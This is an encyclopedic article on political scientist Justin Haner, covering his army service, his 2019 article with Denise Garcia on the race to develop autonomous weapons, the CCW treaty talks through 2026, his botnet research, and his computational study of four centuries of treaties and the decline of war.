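# Justin Haner: Academic Career and Research on Autonomous Weapons, Cybersecurity and International Law

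## Education, army service and doctoral study at Northeastern, 2007–2023

Justin K. Haner is an American political scientist who studies international security, international law and the organisations that states set up to keep the peace. Readers interested in military AI are most likely to know Haner from a short article in the journal *Global Policy*. *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (Haner and Garcia, 2019) listed the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the top competitors in developing autonomous weapons. Haner was then a doctoral student at Northeastern University in Boston, where Denise Garcia was a professor.

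An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Specialists call one meant for use against people a lethal autonomous weapon, while campaigners and newspapers call it a "killer robot". A drone is remote-controlled if a pilot steers it from another continent and decides what it hits, however much software it carries. Garcia (2015), in *Killer Robots*, wrote that weapons able to choose targets on their own did not yet exist, though prototypes did. The distinction has since become less clear. The war in Ukraine has brought into wide use loitering munitions, which are uncrewed aircraft that find targets with their own sensors. Northeastern Global News, in *Military AI*, reported a debate over how much control human operators keep over what these aircraft attack.

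### Two degrees and the infantry

Haner began undergraduate study at Northeastern in 2007 and graduated in 2012 with bachelor's degrees in international affairs and criminal justice, both *summa cum laude*. On a CV hosted by Brown University, Haner also lists Dean's List honors and a scholarship for 2007 to 2011, and a win in a 2010 essay contest. Haner's first topic as a doctoral student, domestic terrorism, relates to both undergraduate subjects.

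Haner served as a US Army infantry officer from 2012 to 2016, reached the rank of captain, and held two posts in South Korea. In Dongducheon, 16 miles south of the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas, he led a rapid-response platoon of 44 American and South Korean soldiers in the 2nd Infantry Division. He then moved to Seoul to serve in the Honor Guard of the United Nations Command, the US-led multinational command that dates from the Korean War.

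In *Establishment and Operations of the United Nations Command Honor Guard Company* (2013), United States Forces Korea gave the company three duties outside wartime: performing ceremonies, controlling entry to the command's most sensitive buildings, and defending those buildings in a crisis such as a terrorist threat. A full parade required 53 Americans, 50 South Koreans and five people from other countries. Two American platoons alternated weeks of round-the-clock guard duty. Haner says that in this post he led 150 personnel from four countries through two large joint exercises in 2014, Key Resolve and Ulchi Freedom Guardian.

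Haner's CV lists his Seoul post as "Deputy Director", while the Watson Institute's page *Justin Haner* lists it as "Executive Officer". The army ordinarily calls a company's second-in-command its executive officer, so both titles presumably refer to the same job, with "Deputy Director" chosen for civilian readers.

As an army officer, Haner also designed and taught classes for soldiers on heavy weapons systems, small-unit tactics and effective communication. When he moved into research, he did not start with weapons.

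### From terrorism to treaties

Haner returned to Northeastern for graduate study in political science. According to an earlier CV, the university funded his doctoral study from 2016 to 2021. He received his master's degree in 2018 and his doctorate in 2023. He published only two journal articles in those years, so his conference papers better show how his interests changed.

In the autumn of 2017, Haner gave three papers in about ten weeks, all on terrorism and political regimes. Two of the titles, "Terror in Transition" and "Transitional Theory of Terrorism", emphasize states that are changing regime type, meaning where they fall between democracy and autocracy. Whether such changes bring more terrorism is a different question from whether democracies suffer more of it than dictatorships. If the danger peaks during the change, a study that compares the averages for democracies and autocracies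 could miss it.

Haner never turned this work into a journal article, but its themes of terrorism and regimes reappear in the 2019 article. There, Haner and Garcia warned that autonomous weapons would, among other dangers, "enhance terrorist tactics, empower authoritarian rulers, undermine democratic peace".

Haner turned to technology in 2018, when he began paid work as a research assistant at Northeastern. Through 2018 and 2019 he compiled and analysed data on the lethal uses of AI and on autonomous weapons in war. At the end of August 2018 he presented a paper on "lethal artificial intelligence systems" at the annual meeting of the American Political Science Association (APSA). His article with Garcia appeared in 2019.

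Over the same two years he held a second assistantship, in cybersecurity, at Northeastern's Global Resilience Institute. He worked there on botnets, which are networks of infected computers that someone controls remotely without their owners' knowledge. Criminals and governments use botnets to flood websites with enough traffic to knock them offline, among other purposes. Haner presented papers on botnets in October 2018 and March 2019, and developed the work into a 2021 article with Robert Knake.

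There is also evidence for this assistantship outside the CV. In *Zero Botnets*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Healey and Knake (2018) thanked the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus for access to its botnet data and added that "Justin Haner at Northeastern University made sense of it". In those data, the United States ranked fourteenth in the world by number of infections, but eighth-cleanest of twenty rich countries when adjusted for population. Healey and Knake relied on both rankings to argue that even a very low infection rate, in a country with that many machines, leaves enough infected machines for a powerful attack. The acknowledgement does not specify which calculations were Haner's, but it suggests that by late 2018 he was trusted to analyse large, messy datasets.

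His third subject, and the one he stayed with, was international organisation and war. His papers on it begin in June 2020 with "Organizing Nations", but he had turned to the subject somewhat earlier. *Seedling Grants*, from Northeastern's NULab, the university's centre for digital humanities and computational social science, records a travel grant to Haner for a paper called "Organizing Europe", on "expanding zones of common governance" and the long decline of armed conflict on the continent. Haner's CV lists a 2019 NULab seedling grant (money for pilot research), which is probably the same award mislabelled. If so, he was already studying war in Europe when the autonomous weapons article was in press or only just out.

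Northeastern University's *2019-2020 Award Winners* lists an archival scholarship for Haner from an association for contemporary European studies and a fellowship from the Institute for Humane Studies at George Mason University. In 2019 he also worked as an assistant, doing archival research on how states cooperate in space.

The project then expanded from Europe to the whole world and back to 1648. An April 2021 paper covered international organisation, war and peace "from 1648 to 2020". By March 2022 the title was "Quantifying Anarchy in International Relations", using "anarchy" in the technical sense that no government stands above the states. By then the method was called computational treaty analysis, which means using software to sort very large numbers of treaties by topic, signatories and other features. Haner's 2023 dissertation, *Organizing Peace*, applied it to four centuries of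 international law.

Haner changed topic twice in about three years, though the second change was smaller than the first. His botnet paper of October 2018 already had "multilateral defense systems" in its title, and whether cooperation between states protects them from cyber-attacks is a question fairly close to whether it protects them from each other.

### Teaching

Haner started as a teaching assistant in International Law and in International Conflict and Negotiation, both from 2016 to 2018. He went on to assist in courses on international relations, comparative politics and environmental politics, and in a negotiation course at Harvard in 2018. In 2020 he became an instructor of record, responsible for running his own courses. He taught Research Methods three times in 2020 and 2021, and International Relations once, in the summer of 2020.

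In one classroom exercise, Haner had students hold their own Iowa caucus, a party meeting where voters gather in a room and argue for their candidates, to show them why a random-sample survey may predict the result poorly.

Northeastern's College of Social Sciences and Humanities gave Haner its Outstanding Teaching Award for 2019–2020. APSA included the award in a national list of teaching honours in *Campus Teaching Awards* (2020). In *Winners of the 2020-21 Outstanding Teaching Awards*, Northeastern thanked Haner and four other winners from his year for choosing the next recipients.

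### Denise Garcia and the diplomacy of autonomous weapons

Garcia is the senior partner in Haner's best-known work and had been in the field for years before he arrived. She received a doctorate in international relations and international law in Geneva in 2006. According to HCSS's *GC REAIM Commissioner*, she joined Northeastern the same year, after three years with the World Peace Foundation at Harvard's Belfer Center. According to Northeastern's page *Denise Garcia*, she is vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has testified to the United Nations on lethal autonomous weapons, and sits on a global commission on the responsible military use of AI.

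How Garcia and Haner came to write together can only be inferred. They may well have met in the classroom, since she teaches International Law every semester in Boston and he assisted in a course of that name for two years. She was also on the faculty of the institute that employed him for the cybersecurity work. On the earlier CV, Haner lists her as a referee, along with Mai'a Cross of Northeastern and Paul Poast of the University of Chicago, but this does not show that any of them supervised his dissertation.

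Garcia's subject, and increasingly Haner's, is global governance, meaning the treaties, organisations and shared rules through which states manage common problems without a world government. Some of it is binding law, but much of it is not. In September 2024, for example, more than 60 countries at a summit in Seoul endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI, which affirms human control and international law but is not a treaty. She told Northeastern Global News, in *World leaders want to rein in military AI applications*, that she had played "a very active role" in shaping the draft.

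The main forum for negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, counts 128 states as parties. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement, and they include the states with the most advanced weapons programmes.

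Løvold (2026) recounted in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the CCW's November 2026 review conference. The conference settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Nobody has agreed what that instrument will contain or whether it will be binding. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will now run until 2028.

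Garcia has argued for a treaty throughout, most fully in *The AI Military Race* (2023). Part of her case concerns responsibility. International law developed around people who make decisions and can answer for them in court. If software picks the target and the strike is a crime, the commander can say the choice was not theirs, and a court cannot try the software. US officials have instead favoured rigorous testing and design that would let people use AI in deciding to kill. Garcia thinks this "looks good on paper" but doubts that algorithms can handle the complexity of a war.

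The rest of her argument relies on precedent. Northeastern University, in *Denise Garcia, Professor of Political Science and International Affairs*, says the book draws on earlier agreements over chemical and nuclear weapons, outer space, the ozone layer and Antarctica. The chemical weapons agreement is the closest parallel because it called for governments to give up arms they already had, whereas protecting the ozone layer did not require them to give up any weapons.

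When Garcia's article with Haner came out in 2019, she had already urged the United States, in *Foreign Affairs*, to ban killer robots. She was also two years into a five-year term on an international panel, with ties to Germany's foreign ministry, on regulating autonomous weapons. Haner had spent about a year collecting data on the same weapons. Garcia was thus a party to the dispute the article describes, and her position is clear in it.

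## The 2019 article with Denise Garcia on autonomous weapons

The article grew out of Haner's assistantship on lethal AI and his 2018 conference paper on the same subject. Haner gives the paper's full title as "Lethal Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Implications for International Relations", which suggests that it dealt with how such weapons would affect relations between states in general. Garcia joined him as co-author for the article, which *Global Policy* published in September 2019 and which had a narrower subject, a comparison of countries.

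Haner explains on the research page *Organizing Peace* that the journal's word limit kept Japan, Israel and India out of the seven-page article. He covers them there in a supplement called "The Dark Horses in the Lethal AI Arms Race". Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race*, which previewed a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, named seven leaders in AI research that were all handing more of the killing process to computers: the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and South Korea. Israel is the only one of the seven missing from Haner and Garcia's list, since the EU entry covers Britain and France, which were both members in 2019. The phrase "dark horses" suggests that Haner ranked the three countries below the other five, but the article stopped at five partly for lack of space.

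### The dangers

Haner and Garcia complained that autonomous weapons were advancing "without sufficient public debate or accountability". Laura Díaz's detailed Spanish summary, posted in 2021 on a website of the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), gives the steps of their argument and most of their numbers.

Haner and Garcia expected that the falling costs of computing power and production would soon allow both states and armed groups to make autonomous weapons. As the number of makers grew, it would become harder to hold any of them responsible. Haner and Garcia pointed to the Houthis in Yemen, Islamic State and Boko Haram, all of which had adapted drones for attacks. These cases show that such groups want cheap flying weapons and can get them, though a modified drone with a human pilot is not yet an autonomous weapon.

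Haner and Garcia argued that autonomy would let terrorists attack more precisely and with less chance of getting caught. They also saw an imbalance in cost, because a defensive system has to identify its targets reliably before it fires, which is expensive, while someone who only wants to spread fear can skip that step.

Haner and Garcia's concern about authoritarian rulers was mostly about surveillance. According to the UNAM summary, about 70 Chinese cities were using "social credit" systems to shape people's behavior, and China had held more than 30 meetings with other countries about tools for monitoring and steering public opinion. These tools are not weapons, so this part of the argument depends on a link between watching people and attacking them. Robot soldiers would provide that link, because a ruler who commands them would not have to fear that troops will refuse to fire on a crowd.

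Democracies face a different problem, because autonomous weapons may weaken voters' restraint on their leaders. "Democratic peace" is the theory that democracies rarely go to war with each other, and one common explanation is that voters bear the burden of a war and so hold their leaders back. If machines do the fighting, fewer of those voters' sons and daughters die. In 2019, there was no war that could be used to test whether this would weaken the restraint.

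Haner and Garcia also warned about faults in the software. According to the UNAM summary, they cited an expectation that 85% of AI projects would contain errors caused by the algorithm or by its developers' biases. That figure covers all AI projects, not weapons specifically. Their argument about facial recognition is more persuasive. It makes more mistakes about minority groups, and when it is part of a weapon, a false match means an attack on the wrong person. They added that outsiders can hack these systems and that the systems can behave in ways their programmers did not predict.

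### The five competitors

Haner and Garcia compared the competitors on their efforts to build autonomous weapons, their record and capacity in advanced weapons hardware, and their expertise in AI software. This is sensible because a country can easily have the researchers without the arms factories, or the reverse. All the figures for the five cases below come from the UNAM summary.

Haner and Garcia put the United States first. Its defence budget was larger than those of the other four combined, and autonomy had been a key part of its security strategy since 2012. It had spent $4 billion on autonomous weapons research by 2010 and would reach $18 billion by 2020. It also had the most AI companies and patents. Reluctance at home held it back, as only 25% of Americans trusted AI and some technology companies had refused to do military work.

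The figure for 2020 must have been a plan or a projection, because the article came out in 2019. It also cannot be a single year's spending, because Haner and Garcia put the whole world's military spending on autonomous weapons and AI at $16 billion to $18 billion for 2025. Both dollar figures are probably running totals, which would mean the United States was spending $14 billion over ten years, or about $1.4 billion a year.

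China was the rising power. Its defence budget was about $250 billion, 70% of its people approved of AI, and its government could press companies to hand over their technology. It planned to lead the world in AI by 2030. From 2013 to 2018, Chinese AI projects drew around 60% of the world's AI investment, more than twice as much as American ones. Its weak point was its pool of talented AI researchers, which was only a fifth the size of the American or European one.

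Haner and Garcia based their case for Russia mainly on its intentions. Vladimir Putin had said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and Russia aimed to make 30% of its combat power partly or fully autonomous by 2030. They expected Russia to take humans out of the decision to attack and to accept no international rules on this. A government's target for 2030 is decent evidence of how it will behave in treaty talks, though weak evidence of what it can build.

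Haner and Garcia considered South Korea, where Haner had served as an infantry officer, the leader in autonomous sentry weapons. The Korean firm DoDAAM makes the Super aEgis II, a long-range gun turret that can detect, track and attack a target on its own, and had sold it to the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The country also had the world's highest concentration of robots, about 70,000 AI patents and more than 2,000 AI experts. It pursued robots and AI partly because slowing population growth leaves gaps in its army and factories.

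Haner and Garcia included the European Union on the list for its potential. Its members together had the world's second-largest defence budget, $281 billion, along with 425,000 AI publications and 233,000 patents. But they disagreed about autonomous weapons. France, Germany, Sweden, Italy and Britain were developing military robots with some autonomy, while Austria had joined the campaign to stop killer robots and many others were undecided. Haner and Garcia thought the EU could still become the dominant competitor if it pooled its members' expertise through the new European Defence Fund. Britain, which had one of the larger programmes, left the EU about four months after the article appeared.

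The counts of papers and researchers are the least reliable part of the comparison. In the UNAM summary, the United States and the EU each rank first in both AI publications and number of researchers, while China published twice as many papers as the United States between 2011 and 2015. One can probably reconcile these statements if the United States leads among single countries, the EU as a bloc, and China in those years, but who is ahead then depends on which count one picks. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* makes the general point that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". There is no sign that Haner and Garcia chose their numbers to fit a story. Still, most AI papers have nothing to do with weapons, so counting them all is a poor way to predict who will field an autonomous weapon first.

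### The call for a ban

Haner and Garcia wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. They noted that 61% of people across more than twenty countries opposed these weapons and that at least 28 states had asked for a prohibition, while France, Germany and other rich countries preferred a code of conduct that would keep development within existing law. They did not expect the United States to act under its "America First" policy, so they looked to the EU to lead on global rules.

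The article presents the EU as both a possible winner of the competition to develop autonomous weapons and the actor best placed to end it. A power that could build these weapons but declines to has more standing to seek a ban than one that never could. However, the European Defence Fund and a ban would give the same governments conflicting incentives, and some of them already had programmes to protect.

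The article drew attention well beyond political science. On his *Invited Talks + Interviews* page, Haner lists references to his research in *Forbes*, a BBC News piece, a World Bank report on AI in the public sector, and Wikipedia's entry on the AI arms race. In November 2020 he spoke on "Artificial Intelligence and Data" in Hingham, Massachusetts, as part of a Foreign Policy Association series for the general public. His CV lists no later talks or papers on military AI.

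### Is it an arms race?

Haner and Garcia use the term "arms race" in their title, but it has serious critics. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons, made the fullest case against it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021).

Scharre took his definition of an arms race from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 reserved the term for cases where two or more countries increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time. The rivalry, rather than domestic causes, has to drive the increase. The countries also need roughly comparable strength, and foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. The United States and China arguably meet those last two conditions, but Scharre thought their spending did not fit the definition. Defence budgets normally grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation,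 but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, sometimes by 20 or 25%. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research in the US defence budget for 2020, roughly 0.7% of the total. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at about 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition", decided by which armed forces learn to use the technology well.

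The figures in the 2019 article do not overcome this objection. Wallace's threshold applies to whole defence budgets. Even if the $4 billion and $18 billion were annual sums, which would mean that spending on autonomy grew by about 16% a year, $18 billion would still be a small part of the American defence budget. The EU's defence spending was due to rise by $8 billion in 2021, less than 3%. South Korea's shortage of young people is the kind of domestic cause that Wallace excluded. South Korea and most EU members are also American allies, so it is hard to see them as racing the United States in the way Germany raced Britain before 1914.

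A defender of the label could argue that Wallace's test suits battleships and missiles, which are expensive and easy to count. Software is neither, so intense competition in algorithms might barely affect budgets. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre partly supports this view. He concedes that AI systems are hard to count and that some scholars set no numerical threshold for an arms race. He also borrows from biology the idea of an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates to keep up with the other until people can no longer follow the fighting. Showing that such a race exists would require evidence that one country's programme caused another's, which a comparison of five programmes at about the same date cannot provide.

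Scharre also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and so not a weapon. Haner and Garcia's article holds up better against this objection, because its subject is autonomous weapons, and a gun turret that picks its own targets is plainly a weapon. The objection applies only to the part of their comparison that counts patents and papers.

In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019), Alexander Pascal and Tim Hwang questioned the phrase "arms race" from a different angle. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace republished the piece three months after Haner and Garcia's article. Pascal and Hwang argued that machine learning is a set of tools with uses ranging from recognising objects to composing music, and that nobody can say what "winning" at it would mean for a country. They expected AI to improve existing weapons only gradually, and they thought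 the phrase did harm because governments that believe they are in a race will be slower to share data or work together on problems such as pandemics.

The finishing line is clearer for autonomous weapons, because the test is whether a weapon can find and attack a target without a person, and Russia had set itself a percentage target. The complaint that race language does harm is harder to answer. Haner and Garcia used it to argue for stopping, as did the AI researchers who warned of a "global AI arms race" in a 2015 open letter, but others use it to argue for going faster. In remarks quoted by Lawfare, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that military AI "is going to be a race … and therefore speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". In January 2026 he announced a strategy to "accelerate America’s military AI dominance", which the Kroc Institute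 for International Peace Studies at Notre Dame criticised as likely to be very expensive and to make conflicts and accidents more likely.

Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", meaning that the steps one state takes to feel safer leave others less safe, so they respond in kind. That describes the 2019 evidence better than "arms race" does. The warnings still largely hold, though, because cheap weapons can spread and faulty software can kill the wrong people at any level of spending. Scharre shared some of these fears and was especially worried that armed forces would cut corners on testing. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers were short of time and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. In April 2000, that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people.

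The practical disagreement is over the remedy. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre called a total ban unrealistic because armed forces have so much to gain from autonomous weapons, and he favoured narrower safeguards.

### The treaty talks since 2019

Support for binding rules has grown substantially since Haner and Garcia counted 28 states in favour of a ban. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states favoured opening negotiations in September 2026, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. By the middle of the November review conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These counts measure slightly different things, and supporting negotiations is a weaker position than supporting a ban.

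An expert group finished three years of work on 5 September with a report that affirmed the need for human control and judgment, but Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on cuts to the text. According to Human Rights Watch, these removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Several of the deleted terms had come closest in the draft to addressing Haner and Garcia's warnings about malfunction.

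In November the same thing happened in a single week. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it done within a year. Løvold followed the wording as it grew weaker. By Thursday evening all the key passages were in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term nobody in the room seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft contained a promise to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone, leaving only a promise to "elaborate" an instrument.

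ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. The UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin by the end of 2026.

Haner and Garcia were right about Russia and right that the United States would not lead, but they did not foresee how actively it would help weaken the text. Their hope for the EU has come only partly true. Three EU members (Austria, Belgium and Ireland) were among the seven countries that proposed the negotiations, but France and Germany were not.

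Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997, when they wrote their own treaty after giving up on the CCW. That treaty has more than 150 members, but the United States, China, Russia and South Korea, four of the five competitors Haner and Garcia identified, have never joined.

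## Research on botnets and on four centuries of treaties, 2018–2024

Haner and Robert Knake, a former director for cybersecurity policy at the US National Security Council, published *Breaking botnets* in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2021. The paper, based on Haner's botnet research at the Global Resilience Institute, examines why some countries have many more infected computers than others and which policies reduce the number.

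### How a botnet works

Malicious software gets into a computer, phone or camera, often through a flaw the owner has not patched, and stays inactive until whoever controls the network sends commands. Several hundred thousand infected cameras can knock a website offline in a distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack, though one alone can do little harm.

Healey and Knake wrote in 2018 that botnets might account for as much as 30% of all internet traffic. Most DDoS attacks are criminal, and companies often use them to take down a competitor's website. Governments use them too. Russia attacked Estonia through proxies in 2007, after Estonia removed a statue commemorating Russian soldiers. Iran's attacks on American banks between 2011 and 2013 reportedly cost some of them more than $20 million a month. In 2016 criminals took Twitter, Netflix and PayPal offline by using the Mirai botnet to knock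 out Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites.

Botnets are still a serious problem. In May 2026, Dutch authorities took down a botnet of at least 17 million infected devices that relied on more than 200 servers in the Netherlands, according to The Hacker News.

### Four ways to fight infection

Finland consistently has one of the lowest infection rates in the developed world. Its internet providers have voluntarily agreed to warn the owners of infected machines and, if necessary, quarantine the machines. Japan set up a national clean-up centre in 2008 and still had a significant problem ten years later, while the United States did better than many countries without any coordinated programme. These cases, all from Healey and Knake's report, are hard to generalise from, so Haner built a dataset of about ten million data points on malware and DDoS attacks, covering 191 countries, to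 test the usual advice.

Haner and Knake compared four approaches. The individual approach is to educate citizens about cybersecurity. The technical approach depends on the people who run software and networks to patch flaws, secure servers and prevent "spoofing". Under the isolationist approach, a government restricts what people can do and reach online, as China and Russia do. The multilateral approach relies on cooperation between governments.

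Each packet of data on the internet carries a return address, and faking that address is called spoofing. The operator of a botnet can program the infected machines to spoof, which makes an attack hard to trace. In the late 1990s, security specialists worked out a remedy called BCP-38, in which an internet provider blocks packets leaving its network if their return address does not belong there. In the sample data that Healey and Knake cited, spoofing was possible from only 4.8% of American addresses, but from every block of addresses in many developing countries.

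Haner and Knake found that technical measures consistently worked better than attempts to educate citizens. Wealthier countries were more vulnerable than poorer ones. Countries that restricted internet freedom were significantly less secure than those that favoured openness and multilateral cooperation. Haner and Knake therefore predicted that China's "Digital Silk Road", the internet part of its Belt and Road investment programme, would make both China and the rest of the world less secure.

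### Wealth, freedom and infection

The result on technical measures is plausible because a few large providers can filter most of a country's traffic, whereas education has to reach millions of people, some of whom will still click on bad links. But blocking spoofed packets does not disinfect computers. If countries with good filtering also have fewer infections, a likely reason is that careful providers do many other things well. A country that adopted only the filter might see much less benefit.

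Routine activity theory, which Haner and Knake list among the article's keywords, suggests why wealth might bring more infections. As *Macroeconomic analysis of Malware* (2017) summarises it, the chance of a crime depends on motivated offenders, closeness to targets and the lack of effective guardians. Rich countries offer more targets because they have more devices and more money to steal, and good protection may not fully make up for that.

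Other evidence on wealth is mixed. Healey and Knake described infection rates as extremely low in the least developed countries, high in developing ones, and low and improving in rich ones. This pattern and the 2021 finding could both hold. If the poorest countries have few computers to infect, a straight line fitted to all 191 countries could slope upward even though the richest do fairly well.

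Comparisons between countries also depend on whether infections are counted per person or per computer. Suppose that 1% of computers are infected in two countries, one with 90 computers per 100 people and the other with 20. The first country has four and a half times as many infections per person, though its computers are no more likely to be infected.

The well-studied Conficker worm spread from 2008 through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Elektor's *Abandoned Zombies Haunt the Net* quotes the researchers Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten, who found that peak infection levels were closely related to software piracy and to a country's digital development. They concluded that helping countries develop their digital capabilities could reduce infections in the long run. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that wealth brings vulnerability, although they cover only one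 worm.

The finding on internet freedom matters most for policy and is the hardest to establish. *Assessing the Macro-level Correlates of Malware Infections Using a Routine Activities Framework* found nearly the opposite, that countries with more political freedom were more likely to report malware infections. Differences in reporting may explain this, since a free country with many security companies will probably find and publish more of its own infections. Spamhaus, whose data Haner had analysed for Healey and Knake, detects infected machines by the spam they send, so its data do not depend on governments disclosing infections. If the 2021 article used similar data, as seems likely, its measure is better.

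Even with perfect data, a correlation between countries cannot show that censorship causes infections. Pirated software may be more common in countries with restrictive governments, and its users often miss security updates. On an undated page, Spamhaus listed Vietnam, India and China as the worst affected countries, with more than a million spam-sending machines each. It blamed Asia's high numbers on a shortage of good antivirus software and on providers that had not adopted standard filtering. India is a democracy, so that explanation fits its high count better than censorship does, though raw counts also reflect population.

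Causation could also run the other way, if governments that suffer many attacks respond by tightening control. Haner and Knake had data over time, so one can check whether infections fell after a policy changed. But wealth and censorship change slowly, so most of the variation is still between countries. The prediction about the Digital Silk Road also assumes that countries that copy China's rules will have similar infection rates.

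### Sorting 79,287 treaties

For his dissertation, Haner collected nearly every known treaty that states signed between 1648, the year of the Peace of Westphalia, and 2022. The collection contains 79,287 treaties and more than 200 million words.

Haner instead trained a machine-learning program to sort the treaties. Usually, a researcher labels a sample of texts by hand, and the program learns which words tend to go with each label. The researcher then tests the program on other labelled texts before using it on the rest. Four centuries of treaties are hard to sort this way because legal vocabulary changed a great deal and many early treaties were in Latin or French.

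Haner calls the result the "fossil record" of international relations. On the research page *Organizing Peace*, he charts each topic's share of all treaties in rolling five-year periods. Treaties on conquest, colonisation and peace dominate the 17th and 18th centuries. In the 19th century, states began to sign many more agreements on diplomacy, transport, communication, trade and borders.

Much of the collection is mundane. It includes more than 12,000 agreements on trade and resources, about 2,000 on air travel, 700 on postal services and 500 on railways. More than 1,300 settle land borders, and 700 settle boundaries at sea. Haner thinks the mundane agreements matter because together they made it much easier for states to connect, communicate and cooperate.

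States signed an average of 19.7 treaties a year in the 17th and 18th centuries and 910.4 a year in the 21st, a 46-fold increase. That is about 5.5 doublings over the roughly 287 years between the midpoints of the two periods, or one every 52 years, which fits Haner's description of the rate as "roughly doubling every fifty years".

This average does not reflect a recent change. According to Haner, it took 289 years, until 1937, to reach the first 20,000 treaties, and another 40 years to reach 40,000. The remaining 39,000 or so came in the 45 years to 2022, at about 870 a year. The rate has therefore barely risen since the late 1970s. Haner's argument can still hold, because it concerns the total number of treaties, which is still growing. But the last 45 years give reason to doubt that the total will double again in the next fifty.

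Armitage supports the general picture in *Treaties in Danger*, noting that treaties go back at least to ancient Mesopotamia but became very abundant only in modern times.

Two things inflate the trend, however. Early treaties are more likely to have been lost, while the League of Nations and then the United Nations required members to register new ones. There are also far more states to sign treaties. The UN began with 51 members and now has 193, so the number of possible pairs has risen from 1,275 to 18,528. Some of the growth in treaties is therefore weak evidence of how well any two governments get on.

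### Do treaties prevent war?

Haner's central claim is that the accumulated treaties made states more likely to cooperate than to fight. Treaties could plausibly have this effect because two states that have agreed on their border have one less thing to fight over, and states with trade, transport and diplomatic agreements have more to lose from a war and more ways to settle a dispute.

Haner's most striking evidence is that 67% of treaties in the earliest period came after a war, while well over 99% today come about peacefully.

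The percentages exaggerate the decline in post-war treaties. In the 17th and 18th centuries, states signed an average of 19.7 treaties a year, of which 67%, or about 13, were post-war treaties. In the 21st century, the average is 910.4 a year, and Haner puts the peaceful share at "well over" 99%, which leaves fewer than about nine post-war treaties. Their number has fallen, perhaps a lot, but their share fell mainly because states now sign hundreds of agreements on other matters. Classification errors also matter more when post-war treaties are such a small share of the total. If the program wrongly labelled 1% of recent agreements as post-war treaties, the false ones would outnumber the real ones.

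Fewer post-war treaties need not mean fewer wars, either. In *The Fall and Rise of Peace Treaties*, Fazal reported that since 1950 states have used peace treaties far less often to end wars with each other. The United States signed a peace treaty with Japan after the Second World War, but when Fazal wrote in 2014 it had signed none to end its wars in Afghanistan or Iraq. A war that ends without a treaty does not appear in a collection of treaties. Fazal's explanation is a further problem for Haner, because she argues that the laws of war have multiplied and that governments therefore avoid formal steps that would acknowledge they are at war and bound by those laws. On that view, growth in one kind of treaty has made another kind rarer without making the world more peaceful.

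The direction of cause is also uncertain. States that are already at peace find it easier to negotiate over railways and airspace, so peace may produce treaties. Growing trade and wealth could produce both. To separate these effects, Eslava, Esteves and Rohner (2026) used instrumental variables. This method relies on an outside influence that affects war only by changing how many treaties states sign, so any resulting change in war must come through the treaties. They found that surges in treaty-making promote peace between countries of unequal strength and protect small states from wars with greater powers. This is the best support for Haner's view that treaties themselves help cause peace, but it covers only part of his claim and leaves out relations between equally matched great powers, where the worst wars happen.

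Some historical cases are awkward for this argument. Treaty-making grew throughout the 19th century, and the two world wars followed. Haner can reply that there were still relatively few treaties in 1914, since more than 74% of them belong to the last fifth of the period, roughly since 1947. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is harder to explain this way, because the two countries had signed a friendship treaty in 1997 and a border treaty in 2003. The invasion shows that a treaty offers little protection once one side has decided to break it, though one war does not refute a claim about likelihood.

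### Has war declined at all?

Haner's title presents "the decline of war" as fact, but some specialists dispute it. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made the fullest statistical case against the idea in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found no general downward trend in how readily conflicts between states escalate or how deadly their wars become. The rate at which states started conflicts fell after the Cold War, but it had mostly been rising before then.

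Very large wars are rare, so a long gap between them proves little. Suppose that wars on the scale of the two world wars broke out at random, on average twice a century. The chance of 80 years without one would be about 20%, or about 45% if they averaged one a century. The peace among the great powers since 1945 may well have a cause, but its length alone does not rule out luck.

Braumoeller also argued that an international order, such as the Western one after 1945, can keep the peace among its members while making conflict with a rival order more likely. A worldwide count of treaties obscures this difference, because a military alliance aimed at a third country adds as much to the total as a peace agreement does. Sorting treaties by topic and signatory, as Haner has done, could help separate the two effects and would test the argument better than the total does.

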